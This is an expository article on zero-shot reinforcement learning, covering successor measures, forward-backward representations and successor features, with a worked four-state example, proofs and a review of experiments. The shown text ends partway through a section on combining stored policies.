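# Zero-shot reinforcement learning: agents trained to act well for any reward function

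## Acting well for a reward that is not yet known

Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent in an environment before anyone has decided what the agent should do there. Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a reward, a number that scores the agent's situation at each moment, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, so a new reward requires new training. In the zero-shot setting, the agent learns from the environment without a reward. When someone later supplies a reward function, the agent should act well on it at once, without further learning or planning. The main methods are forward-backward representations and universal successor features. Since about 2023, researchers have also used the name "behavioral foundation model" for a pretrained family of policies that a user can prompt with a reward, a goal or a demonstration, by analogy with language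 models, which are trained once and then respond to many prompts.

### States, actions and rewards

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary. A state describes the agent's situation, such as the position and speed of every joint of a robot. In each state the agent picks an action, and transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. A policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each state, though some authors assign it to state and action together. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now the weight $\gamma^t$, so later rewards count for less. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from now on.

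The Q-function of a policy gives the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy. A policy is optimal for a reward if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. A reward-free environment has states, actions, transition probabilities and a discount factor, but no reward function.

A very small environment with four states, H, A, B and D, is enough to show most of the ideas. From the hub H, the agent can stay or go to A, B or D. From A or B, it can stay or return to H. In D it can only stay, and whether that is bad depends on the reward. Moves always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.9.

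Under the policy "go to A and stay", the agent moves from H to A, stays at A, and returns from B to H. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 per step and the other states give none. Starting from H, the agent receives discounted rewards of 0, 0.9, 0.81, and so on. These sum to 9, which is the Q-value of the action "go to A" in state H under this policy.

### The successor measure

That calculation mixed two things, how long the policy spends in each state and what each state pays. The time spent does not depend on the reward at all, so an agent can learn it before any reward exists. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, built a description of states on this, the successor representation. Two states should have similar descriptions if similar states follow them. For a policy $\pi$ the definition is

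$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s' \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi),$$

the expected discounted time the agent will spend in $s'$ if it starts in $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. For "go to A and stay" from H the result is 1 at H, from the starting step, and 9 at A. B and D get 0. The total is 10, which equals $1/(1-\gamma)$, and it is 10 for every policy and every starting point.

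In the full table for this policy, each row is a starting state, and each column gives the discounted time spent in one state.

| Start | H | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each row of the table shows how much the policy will visit each state in the future, from that row's starting state. Each column gives the policy's value from every starting state when the reward is 1 in that column's state and 0 elsewhere. Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values*, list both interpretations among several equivalent definitions of the table, along with the closed formula $M = (\mathrm{Id} - \gamma P)^{-1}$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix.

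The rows also depend on one another. The row for B is one unit of time at B plus 0.9 times the row for H, because the policy goes from B to H. In general $M = \mathrm{Id} + \gamma P M$, a form of the Bellman equation, which most of reinforcement learning relies on. The agent can use this equation to learn from single observed moves, without any reward. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, it shifts its estimate of the row for $s$ slightly towards one unit at $s$ plus $\gamma$ times its current estimate of the row for $s'$.

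A table cannot list every position of a robot arm, because the positions form a continuum. The arm also practically never occupies exactly the same position twice, so an agent rewarded only for hitting one exact target would never earn the reward. Blier and colleagues therefore extended Dayan's successor representation to continuous spaces as a measure, now usually called the successor measure, which assigns expected discounted time to regions of states. A neural network learns the density of this measure relative to $\rho$, the distribution of states in the training data. Their learning rule avoids the problem of infinitely rare rewards by treating the state reached at each step in the data as a target that was hit. If the training data cover the four states of the example equally, $\rho$ is 0.25 for each, and the densities for "go to A and stay" from H are 4 at H and 36 at A.

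Definitions of the successor measure differ between papers. Some authors start counting from the next state, which changes the example's values from 1 at H and 9 at A to 0 and 10. Others multiply everything by $1-\gamma$, which gives 0.1 at H and 0.9 at A. With this scaling, the average of the successor measure over starting states is a probability distribution over states, called the occupancy measure. If the agent always starts in H, the example policy's occupancy measure is also 0.1 at H and 0.9 at A.

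### Why the value is linear in the reward

The return adds up rewards step by step. Grouping the steps by the state in which they fall gives

$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\, r(s'), \qquad\text{or in short}\qquad Q^\pi_r = M^\pi r.$$

For a fixed policy, the Q-function is therefore linear in the reward. Doubling the reward doubles the Q-values, and the Q-values for the sum of two rewards are the sum of their Q-values. The first reward above, 1 in A, gives $9 \times 1 = 9$. If a second reward is 1 in D and 0.2 in A, the same policy from the same start earns $9 \times 0.2 = 1.8$. The sum of the two rewards gives $9 + 1.8 = 10.8$. Each further reward would take one short multiplication, without running the agent again.

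Linearity holds only while the policy stays fixed. The best policy for the second reward goes to D and stays, which earns 9 from H, five times what the trip to A earns. The best achievable value is 9 for each reward separately, but 10.8 rather than 18 for their sum, because the agent cannot stay in A and D at the same time. So a single successor measure gives the value of one policy for any reward, but it doesn't determine which policy is best. Most of the difficulty of zero-shot reinforcement learning arises because the best policy changes with the reward and each policy has its own successor measure.

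### The problem as its authors state it

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, stated the problem in the form that later work mostly follows. The agent observes transitions (a state, an action and the next state) without rewards and uses them to compute a compact representation of the environment. Once someone specifies a reward function, the agent must use this representation to produce a good policy immediately, with only elementary computation and no further planning or learning. Ideally, the policy does about as well as one that ordinary reinforcement learning would find from the same data with rewards added.

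The agent can receive the reward as an explicit function, such as 1 at a known goal and 0 elsewhere, or as a modest number of states labelled with their rewards. Touati and colleagues call only the first case truly zero-shot and describe the second as few-shot with zero planning, but the field calls both zero-shot. The set-up has changed little since their work. For example, *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) pretrains on a static reward-free dataset, then uses a small set of reward-labelled states without updating the pretrained representation.

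The term "elementary computation" has no agreed limit. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) rule out fine-tuning, which draws on new data at test time, and planning, which creates behaviour that the representation did not already contain. They propose instant extraction as a reference point, where the computation needed to find the policy does not grow with the number of policies the representation encodes. Searching through stored policies does not meet this standard, and they place it in what they call a fuzzy region.

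The meaning of "good" also varies. Di Ventura and colleagues make optimal policies the objective, whereas Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, call a method zero-shot if it adapts to a reward without updating its neural networks, even if the resulting behaviour is mediocre. The second definition seems more useful because it leaves the quality of the behaviour as something to measure.

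### Storing every answer in advance

If practicality does not matter, the problem is easy. As Touati and colleagues describe, one can list all possible rewards up to some precision and learn the optimal policy for each beforehand. The four-state environment needs less preparation, because only 16 policies always choose the same action in the same state (four choices at H, two at A, two at B, one at D), and for any reward one of them is optimal. An agent could store a successor table for each of these policies, multiply each table by the reward once the reward is known, and follow the policy with the highest values.

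This does not scale, because 100 states with two actions each already give $2^{100}$ such policies, about $10^{30}$. In a continuous state space, a reward function assigns a number to each of infinitely many states, and any list that covers these functions at a useful precision is too long to learn from.

Practical methods compress the reward into a task vector $z$, a list of $d$ numbers, and train one policy network that takes $z$ as an extra input. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, points out that if $z$ is finite, some different rewards must share the same $z$ and hence the same policy, so the mathematical question is which rewards to group together. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same limitation in decoding, where recovering a reward from $z$ is necessarily approximate because reward functions hold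 more information than $d$ numbers can.

Suppose that, in the small example, $z$ recorded only the rewards at A and B. Then a reward of 1 at D and 0 elsewhere would give the same $z$, (0, 0), as a reward of 0 everywhere. The agent would behave the same way in both cases and would go to D only by luck.

Compression may work because the policies for different rewards overlap. As Touati and colleagues note, learning to get from one place to another through a third is related to learning each leg. In the example, every route from A to B or D passes through H, so what the agent learns about leaving A is useful for several rewards.

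### Goal-reaching, planning and reward-free exploration

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent to reach any state that a user names. It is the setting closest to zero-shot reinforcement learning, and Di Ventura and colleagues class it as a special case in which the goal itself is the task vector. However, it has no way to combine goals after training. Suppose the reward per step is 1 in D, 0.5 in A and −10 in H, and the agent starts in A. Values learned separately for each goal favor D, at 8.1 against 5 for staying in A. But the way to D runs through H. With the penalty counted, the trip is worth $0.5 - 9 + 8.1 = -0.4$, so the agent should stay in A. Blier and colleagues point out more generally that values learned for single target states do not show how to handle rewards spread over many states. But if users will only ever ask for single goals, Ollivier thinks zero-shot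 methods are arguably unnecessary and plain goal-reaching is better.

An agent can also plan with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The model doesn't depend on the policy, so it can be used for any reward, but once the reward is known the agent has to search through imagined futures to find a policy. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, add that generating accurate trajectories over long periods has proved difficult. A successor measure already contains the sum over future time steps, so the agent doesn't have to generate the states in between. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review that covers the successor representation, describes this as a form of caching, in which the agent can answer certain queries with little computation but loses accuracy on the rest.

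Reward-free exploration is a similar problem, but it allows planning after the reward is known. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let the agent explore without a reward and then give it one, possibly chosen by an adversary. For each state and time step, their algorithm assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and learns policies that get there. It then mixes these policies to collect a dataset, estimates the transition probabilities from it, and runs a planner once for each reward it receives.

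With high probability, the one dataset is enough to compute near-optimal policies for any number of rewards without collecting more data. The number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, whereas for a reward known in advance it grows only linearly. Jin and colleagues prove that this extra factor is unavoidable. They study how much data to collect and place no limit on computation after the reward arrives. Zero-shot work restricts that computation and often takes the dataset as fixed. An agent could explore in the way Jin and colleagues propose and then train a zero-shot method on the data it gathered.

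### Where the behaviour comes from

When an ordinary agent prefers certain states, its reward is usually the obvious explanation. A zero-shot agent has no such reward during pretraining. If it handles some states well and others badly, or drifts towards some of them when it has no task, the cause must be the environment, the data, or design choices such as the length of $z$ and how it is sampled during training.

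These choices affect behaviour even before a reward exists. Touati and Ollivier's agent explores by drawing $z$ at random and following the corresponding policy for a while, so the distribution of $z$ partly determines where the agent goes and what it learns next. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) offers a direct way to look for such effects, though it compares exploration objectives rather than zero-shot agents. It runs six reward-free objectives in one environment and draws 50 trajectories from each at the start of training, at two points along the way and at the end. Because the environment is the same, systematic differences in where the trajectories go come from the objective.

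In the four-state example, H is no better than D without a reward. But the agent can reach everything from H and nothing from D, and for that reason alone a training procedure might represent H more accurately or keep the agent near it. Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can influence its future state, and researchers still dispute whether training for all rewards implicitly favours states with high empowerment.

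Researchers also disagree about what training should aim for. Touati and Ollivier hold that one learned pair of functions, a forward function and a backward function, can encode every optimal policy. The inner product of the two functions approximates the successor measure of each policy in a family. Researchers who use successor features hold that one must first describe rewards with a fixed set of functions of the state, so the results depend on choosing those functions well. Ollivier argues for maximising expected return directly, under an explicit probability distribution over possible rewards. Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite representation cannot be exact for all rewards in a continuous environment, and they aim instead for one step of improvement over the policy that produced the data.

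Experiments can address some of the differences between them, namely how close to optimal these agents come on reward functions they have not seen and what they do before they are given one. Other differences concern which reward functions and states a limited representation serves best, and whether those states include ones from which an agent can control a lot.

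## The view that one learned pair of functions encodes every optimal policy

In 2021 Touati and Ollivier proved that a pair of functions can encode an optimal policy for every bounded reward in an environment. The forward function $F(s,a,z)$ takes a state, an action and a task vector, and the backward function $B(s')$ takes a possible later state. Both return a list of $d$ numbers. Training uses only observed transitions, so the user does not have to supply features or a list of likely tasks. Given a reward, the agent computes a task vector by averaging over the data, then follows the corresponding policy. This policy is optimal if training is perfect, and otherwise its shortfall in return is at most proportional to the training error.

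### Why the policy is optimal

The proof starts from a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each task vector $z$, and places two requirements on it. $F$ and $B$ must reproduce the successor measure of every policy in the family:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') = F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s').$$

Here $F^\top B$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\rho$ is the data distribution. $B$ does not depend on $z$, so one description of the states $s'$ has to serve all policies, and $F$ has to absorb the differences between them. The policies, in turn, must be greedy for $F^\top z$, which means that in each state they pick the action for which it is highest:

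$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

Now take any reward $r$. The Q-function of $\pi_z$ is its successor measure multiplied by the reward, so the factorisation gives

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')\,r(s') = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\,[\,r(s')\,B(s')\,].$$

The task vector $z_r$ is the average over the data of the reward times the backward function. For any $z$, the formula $F(s,a,z)^\top z_r$ gives the Q-function of the policy $\pi_z$ on reward $r$. The proof then sets $z$ equal to $z_r$, so the Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. Since $\pi_{z_r}$ maximises this same quantity in each state, it is greedy for its own Q-function.

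A policy with this property is optimal, because its Q-function satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s_1}\big[\max_{a_1} Q(s_1,a_1)\big],$$

where $s_1$ is the next state. This is the Bellman equation for optimal behaviour, and its only solution is the optimal Q-function. Put loosely, if no single change of action improves the policy anywhere, then no series of changes does either.

Touati and Ollivier prove the result for rewards that may depend on the action as well as the state, with a backward function $B(s,a)$. Their proof also covers random transitions and continuous spaces, where integrals replace the sums. The theorem assumes that the two requirements hold exactly for every $z$.

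The theorem supplies only one optimal policy for each reward that adds up over time. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) points out that these greedy policies may all be deterministic. That is enough for additive rewards, which always have a deterministic optimal policy, but not for some other objectives. For example, in an environment with one state and two actions, an agent that should try both actions equally often must choose at random, and an exact forward-backward representation may contain no such policy. Bagatella and colleagues add a bonus for randomness during training. They prove that the resulting larger family of policies contains a near-optimal one for any differentiable function of the occupancy measure, although the agent has to search for it once it is given the objective.

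### An exact solution for four states

The environment with the hub H and the states A, B and D has an exact solution with $d = 4$, provided that rewards depend only on the state. (One of the states shares its letter with the backward function, which always appears here with its argument, as in $B(s')$.)

Let $B(s')$ have one entry per state, in the order H, A, B, D, with $1/\rho(s')$ in the entry for $s'$ and 0 in the others. If the data cover the states equally, $\rho$ is 0.25 everywhere, and D has the vector $(0,0,0,4)$. In the average that defines the task vector, $\rho(s')$ cancels $1/\rho(s')$, so $z$ is the list of the four rewards. The factorisation then determines $F(s,a,z)$, whose four entries are the discounted times that the agent spends in each state if it takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows the best policy for the rewards in $z$.

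Suppose the reward is 1 in D and 0.2 in A, so that $z = (0, 0.2, 0, 1)$. The best policy goes to D from everywhere. Even in A, staying for good earns 2, while leaving for D earns 8.3. For the four actions available in H, the forward function and its product with $z$ are:

| Action in H | Time in H | Time in A | Time in B | Time in D | $F^\top z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
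| Go to A | 1.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 7.29 | 7.47 |
| Go to B | 1.81 | 0 | 0.9 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| Go to D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The last column contains the Q-values, and "go to D" has the highest. The policy we used to compute the rows also goes to D from H, so the policy and the forward function are consistent. The rows change with $z$. If the only reward were in A, the row for "stay" would be $(1.9, 8.1, 0, 0)$, because the agent would wait one step and then leave for A.

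### What exactness costs

Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact solution exists in every finite environment if $d$ is at least the number of states times the number of actions. Much as in the example, they take an optimal policy for the reward that each $z$ encodes and write the policy's successor measure into $F$. The proof assumes that every task has already been solved, so the exact solution is another way of storing all the answers in advance. For a maze of 11 by 11 cells with five actions, this construction uses up to 605 dimensions. Zheng and colleagues later proved that an exact solution cannot use fewer dimensions than there are state-action pairs.

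The exact forward function is also hard to learn because it jumps. Suppose the reward is 1 in A and 0.99 in D. After staying in H for one step, the agent goes to A, and the row for "stay" is $(1.9, 8.1, 0, 0)$. If the reward in D is 1.01 instead, the agent goes to D and the row becomes $(1.9, 0, 0, 8.1)$. The Q-value rises only from 8.1 to about 8.18, but all the predicted visits to A have moved to D. A neural network that varies smoothly with $z$ can only approximate such a jump.

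In continuous spaces no finite $d$ gives an exact solution, and Touati and Ollivier call their theorem "somewhat spurious" there. In practice the method therefore relies on approximation with a moderate $d$, which they support with an example. An agent on a ring of $k$ cells can step left, step right or stay, and each task is to reach one chosen cell. If the cells are spaced evenly around a unit circle, $B(s')$ can be the two coordinates of cell $s'$, and $F(s,a,z)$ the coordinates of the cell to which the action leads. When $z$ is the target's coordinates, $F^\top z$ is the cosine of the angle between the next cell and the target, which is largest for the action that brings the agent closest. Two dimensions are therefore enough for any number of goals $k$, and $2n$ dimensions are enough on an $n$-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges.

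The example covers only goal-reaching, and its $F^\top B$ is not the successor measure. Touati and Ollivier show that, for goal-reaching alone, it is enough in principle for $B$ to give each state a different vector, but they could not show that their training procedure finds such a solution. So in the experiments below, an agent could reach every goal with a small $d$ and still have no good policy for many other rewards.

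Touati and colleagues give a more general reason to expect compression to work. The eigenvalues of a matrix show how much each of its basic patterns contributes, and a matrix compresses well when a few of them are much larger than the rest. For an agent that wanders at random on a ring of $n$ cells, the eigenvalues of the one-step transition matrix are $\cos(2\pi k/n)$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$, and many of them are close to 1. The successor measure sums discounted transitions over the whole future, which spreads the eigenvalues out. With a discount factor near 1, an eigenvalue of $1-\varepsilon$ becomes roughly $1/\varepsilon$, so after the first one the eigenvalues fall off in proportion to $1/k^2$. A model with few dimensions therefore loses much less of the successor measure than of the one-step transitions.

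### Learning the two functions from transitions

The successor measure obeys a Bellman equation, and the training procedure uses it for all policies $\pi_z$ together. After a transition from $s$ to $s_1$, the density for a later state $s'$ should satisfy

$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') = \frac{\mathbb{1}[s'=s]}{\rho(s')} + \gamma\, F(s_1,a_1,z)^\top B(s'), \qquad a_1 = \pi_z(s_1),$$

on average over the possible next states. The first term on the right brings back the problem of infinitely rare rewards, because in a continuous space a randomly drawn $s'$ is never exactly the current state.

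The way around this is to square the difference between the two sides, average it over states $s'$ drawn from the data, and multiply out. In the cross term, the probability $\rho(s')$ of drawing $s'$ cancels the $1/\rho(s')$, which leaves $F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)$, a quantity that every transition provides. The square of the troublesome term does not depend on $F$ or $B$, so it has no effect on learning. The remaining loss is

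$$\mathcal{L}(F,B) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s') - \gamma\,\bar F(s_1,a_1,z)^\top \bar B(s')\big)^2\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)\big].$$

The last term raises the predicted density at the state where the agent was. The squared term pulls the prediction for every other state towards $\gamma$ times the prediction from the next step. Blier and colleagues had used this kind of update for a single fixed policy, and Touati and Ollivier extended it to a family of policies that changes during training.

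One round of training consists of the following steps:

1. The agent draws a random $z$ for each episode, acts on the current estimate of $F^\top z$, and stores the transitions. In the mazes it moves at random instead, and a fixed dataset can replace this step altogether.
2. The algorithm draws three separate batches of 128: transitions, states $s'$ and task vectors.
3. It chooses the next action $a_1$ with a softened version of the maximum, which spreads some probability over the other actions. This avoids the instability that the jumps in $F$ would cause.
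4. It computes the loss and adjusts $F$ and $B$. The barred functions are target networks, copies that follow the current networks slowly so that the targets do not shift at every step. After each cycle of 40 adjustments, the copies move 5% of the way.

The task vectors have random directions and heavy-tailed random lengths, so both short and very long vectors occur. The algorithm rescales $z$ into a bounded range before passing it to $F$, which is harmless because multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the best policy. Drawing more task vectors requires no extra experience, since a single transition can train the policies for any number of them. Touati and Ollivier note that a designer who knows something about the likely rewards could draw $z$ from a matching distribution instead.

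A further term in the loss keeps $B$ close to orthonormal by pushing the average of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ over the data towards the identity matrix. The factorisation does not determine $F$ and $B$ uniquely, because one can multiply $B$ by any invertible matrix and compensate in $F$ without changing any policy. Without a constraint, one function could shrink while the other grew. In the four-state example, the extra term would replace the 4 in each backward vector by 2. The entries of $F$ would double, the task vector would halve, and all Q-values would stay the same.

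Training is circular because $F$ defines the policies, which in turn determine what $F$ should predict. Zheng and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear whether training converges. Touati and Ollivier describe training as a search for a fixed point and note that, as usual in temporal-difference learning, the true loss cannot be observed. A falling training loss is therefore weak evidence that the policies are good.

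Touati and colleagues later made small changes to the training method. For continuous actions, which cannot all be compared, they trained a separate policy network to approximate the maximizing action. They also added a loss that concentrates training on $F^\top z$, the only part of $F$ that the policies use, and found that it made a modest difference.

### From training error to lost return

Touati and Ollivier also bound what an imperfect representation can cost. Fix a reward $r$ whose largest absolute value is $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$. Suppose that, for every state and action, the learned density $F^\top B$ for the policy $\pi_{z_r}$ differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over the data distribution. Then the return of $\pi_{z_r}$ falls short of the optimum by at most

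$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\lVert r\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

from any starting state.

Multiplying the density error by the reward shows that $F^\top z_r$ differs from the true Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty$. The product $F^\top z_r$ is also the exact optimal Q-function of a reward that differs from $r$ by at most $2\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty$. Optimal Q-functions change by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the change in the reward, so $F^\top z_r$ is within $2\varepsilon\lVert r\rVert_\infty/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal Q-function for $r$. Adding the two errors gives the bound.

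With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below one third. The density averages $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Touati and Ollivier used in their mazes. At that discount factor, $\varepsilon$ has to stay below a third of one percent of the average density.

The result also assumes that the learned functions are accurate in every state and for every action, including those rare in the data, at the $z$ that the user's reward produces. The training loss controls only the average error over the data and over random task vectors. A finer version of the result shows that only errors at state-action pairs one step away from the optimal path matter, but that path is unknown until the reward is given.

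In continuous spaces, no ordinary density can represent the fact that the agent is certain to be in its starting state at time zero. For this case, Touati and Ollivier prove the same bound using a weaker measure of distance between the true and learned successor measures, but the bound covers only rewards that change gradually from state to state.

Another result bounds the loss from a finite $d$ when training succeeds as well as it can. If $F$ is the best possible match for a given $B$, the agent acts optimally for the projection of the reward onto the span of $B$, which is the closest reward that a weighted sum of the $d$ backward features can produce. Its return falls short of optimal by at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest difference between the reward and its projection. Suppose the backward function in the four-state environment gives A and B the same features. A reward of 1 in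 A then projects to 0.5 in A and 0.5 in B. From H the agent is indifferent between the two, and if it chooses B it earns nothing instead of 9. The bound allows a loss of 10, so it is close to tight here.

### Turning a reward into a task vector

If the reward is a known formula, the agent can compute $z_r$ by averaging $r(s)B(s)$ over stored states. If the reward is only observable, the agent needs samples, which should come from the same distribution as the training data. With $N$ samples, the additional shortfall is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/N}$, so a large $d$ makes the reward harder to estimate even though it improves the model of the environment.

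The four-state example shows why. Ten randomly sampled states have a 5.6% chance of missing D, and the exact solution would then treat D as worth nothing. In a continuous space, the samples miss almost every state, so an exact agent would pursue only the sampled points, whereas a smaller $d$ spreads each observed reward over similar states. Touati and Ollivier therefore recommend learning a separate reward model when environment data are plentiful but reward samples are few. If the samples come from a different distribution, for instance because the agent collects them while following a learned policy, averages of $B(s)B(s)^\top$ under the two distributions can correct for this.

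When the task is to reach a known state $g$, no averaging is necessary, and $z = B(g)$ is enough. Forbidden states enter with a minus sign:

$$z = B(g) - \lambda \sum_i B(s_i).$$

The user has to choose $\lambda$. In the example, if the agent is in A, the goal is D and the forbidden state is H, every route to the goal passes through H. The trip is worth $4(8.1 - 0.9\lambda)$, so the agent leaves A if $\lambda$ is below 9 and otherwise stays. The data distribution also affects the result, because each backward vector in the exact solution contains a factor $1/\rho$. If H made up 70% of the data and D 10%, the same $\lambda$ would count for a seventh as much relative to the goal.

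When the task is to reach the nearer of two equally good goals, the task vector is $B(g_0) + B(g_1)$. The optimal Q-function for this task is not a weighted sum of the Q-functions for the separate goals. The forward-backward agent can still produce this Q-function, because the summed vector also selects a new policy through $F$.

### The first experiments

Touati and Ollivier tested the method in four environments. They are the origin of the claim that it works in practice.

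- Discrete Maze is a grid of 11 by 11 cells with four rooms. Moves always succeed.
- Continuous Maze is a square with walls, in which each move covers a tenth of the side length, plus a little random noise.
- FetchReach is a simulated robot arm whose gripper must reach a point in space. The state has 10 numbers, and the agent chooses among six movements.
- Ms. Pacman is the Atari game, with screen images as input. The goals are the 148 positions that the player can reach, and an episode ends when a monster catches the player.

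The comparison method was a goal-conditioned DQN, a deep Q-network that takes the goal as an additional input. For Ms. Pacman, it also used hindsight experience replay, which relabels stored episodes as if a state the agent reached had been its goal. Each method trained for 800 epochs of 1,000 gradient steps, with three random seeds.

The forward-backward agent did better as $d$ increased, and at the best $d$ it matched the goal-conditioned method in all four environments without needing more experience. In Ms. Pacman, the DQN failed completely without hindsight relabelling, and even with it learned more slowly than the forward-backward agent. The trend with $d$ is less certain in that game, because the versions with 50 and 100 dimensions trained for only 200 epochs. In Discrete Maze, performance dropped at $d = 25$, where the agent often stopped right next to the goal and earned nothing,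 since only the goal cell gives a reward. The estimated values were blurred at that size and much sharper at $d = 75$.

These results support a narrower claim than the theorem. All of the measured tasks were goal-reaching tasks, which may need far fewer dimensions than arbitrary rewards, as the ring example shows. In FetchReach and Ms. Pacman, the backward function also had less to represent, because its input was only the position of the gripper or the player. $F$ still took the full state as input, including the whole screen in the game. An agent trained this way can handle any reward that depends only on position, linearly or not, but it cannot represent one that depends on, say, where the monsters are.

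For other rewards, the evidence from 2021 consists of individual trajectories. Touati and Ollivier show agents in mazes and Ms. Pacman that reach a goal while avoiding forbidden regions, go to the nearer of two goals, and pass up a small reward nearby for a larger one further away. One path in Ms. Pacman was longer than necessary because a monster appeared on the best route. A few successful trajectories show that the task vector arithmetic can work, but not how often it works or how the results compare with those of an agent trained on the same reward. Touati and colleagues later described this early testing as limited to goal-reaching in a few environments, and they and others then measured performance on a wider range of rewards.

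### Limits that the authors conceded

Touati and Ollivier state that their method does not solve exploration. It assumes data that already cover the environment well, and an agent cannot learn to use parts it has never seen. They also accept that an agent prepared for every reward may do worse on a particular one than an agent trained for it. To reduce this loss, they suggest a larger $d$, a backward function that receives only the relevant parts of the state, or fine-tuning, in which the agent learns a correction to the Q-function from real rewards. They did not need fine-tuning in their experiments.

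Because the task vector has only $d$ numbers, the method treats any reward uncorrelated with $B$ as zero. Touati and Ollivier expect it to lose mainly local detail, because a low-dimensional model favours smooth, long-range structure. Computation grows only linearly with $d$, so they see network size as the practical limit.

Updates could also become very noisy in large environments. Each update compares a state with a second state drawn independently from the data, and in a large environment most such pairs have little to do with each other. Touati and Ollivier did not see this problem in their experiments. They suggest choosing states related to the current one, as hindsight relabelling does, or keeping running averages so that each state interacts with many others.

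Touati and colleagues also leave open how far forward-backward representations can scale, and they expect that large problems will need some prior knowledge about which rewards matter. A forward-backward representation has to summarise the long-term future under a wide range of policies, which is much more to learn than the single steps a world model learns.

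## The view that rewards must first be described by features

Forward-backward training learns the functions that describe states, whereas an older approach starts with them. A designer chooses or learns $d$ features of the state, $\varphi(s)$, treats every reward as a weighted sum of them, and then trains policies for such rewards. If training succeeds, the agent is optimal for any reward that is exactly a weighted sum of the features. The results therefore depend on the features, and much recent research on this approach is about how to learn them.

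### Successor features

Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features in 2017. The successor features of a policy are the expected discounted sums of the features along its path:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t \varphi(s_t)\;\Big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \pi\Big].$$

If the reward is $r(s) = \varphi(s)^\top z$ for some list of weights $z$, the weights are the same at every step and can move outside the sum. The value of the policy is then the same weighted sum of its successor features:

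$$Q^\pi_r(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top z.$$

In the four-state environment, let the first feature be 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, and the second be 1 in D and 0 elsewhere. From H, the policy "go to A and stay" has successor features (9, 0), and "go to D and stay" has (0, 9). A reward of 1 in A and 0.4 in D has weights $z = (1, 0.4)$, so the first policy earns 9 and the second earns 3.6.

Successor features are a compressed successor measure, since $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the sum over all states $s'$ of $M^\pi(s,a,s')\,\varphi(s')$. With one feature per state, the compression loses nothing, and $\psi$ is a row of the successor table. Successor features obey a Bellman equation, $\psi^\pi(s,a) = \varphi(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi^\pi(s_1,a_1)]$, in which each feature takes the place of the reward, so ordinary methods for learning values work for them too.

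### Combining stored policies

Successor features evaluate a policy on a new reward, but the agent still has to find a good policy. Barreto and colleagues proposed generalised policy improvement, which starts from a library of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ with known successor features. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top z.$$

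The resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. The agent could do at least as well as any of them by taking the chosen action and then following the stored policy under which that action has the highest value. Choosing again at each later step cannot lower the return.

The combined policy can also be much better than any of the policies it combines. Suppose the library contains two policies for the four-state environment. "Shuttle" moves back and forth between H and A, returns from B to H, and stays in D. "Stay put" never leaves the state it is in. The table gives their successor features for the four actions in H.

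| Action in H | Shuttle | Stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | (4.26, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Go to A | (4.74, 0) | (9, 0) |
| Go to B | (3.84, 0) | (0, 0) |
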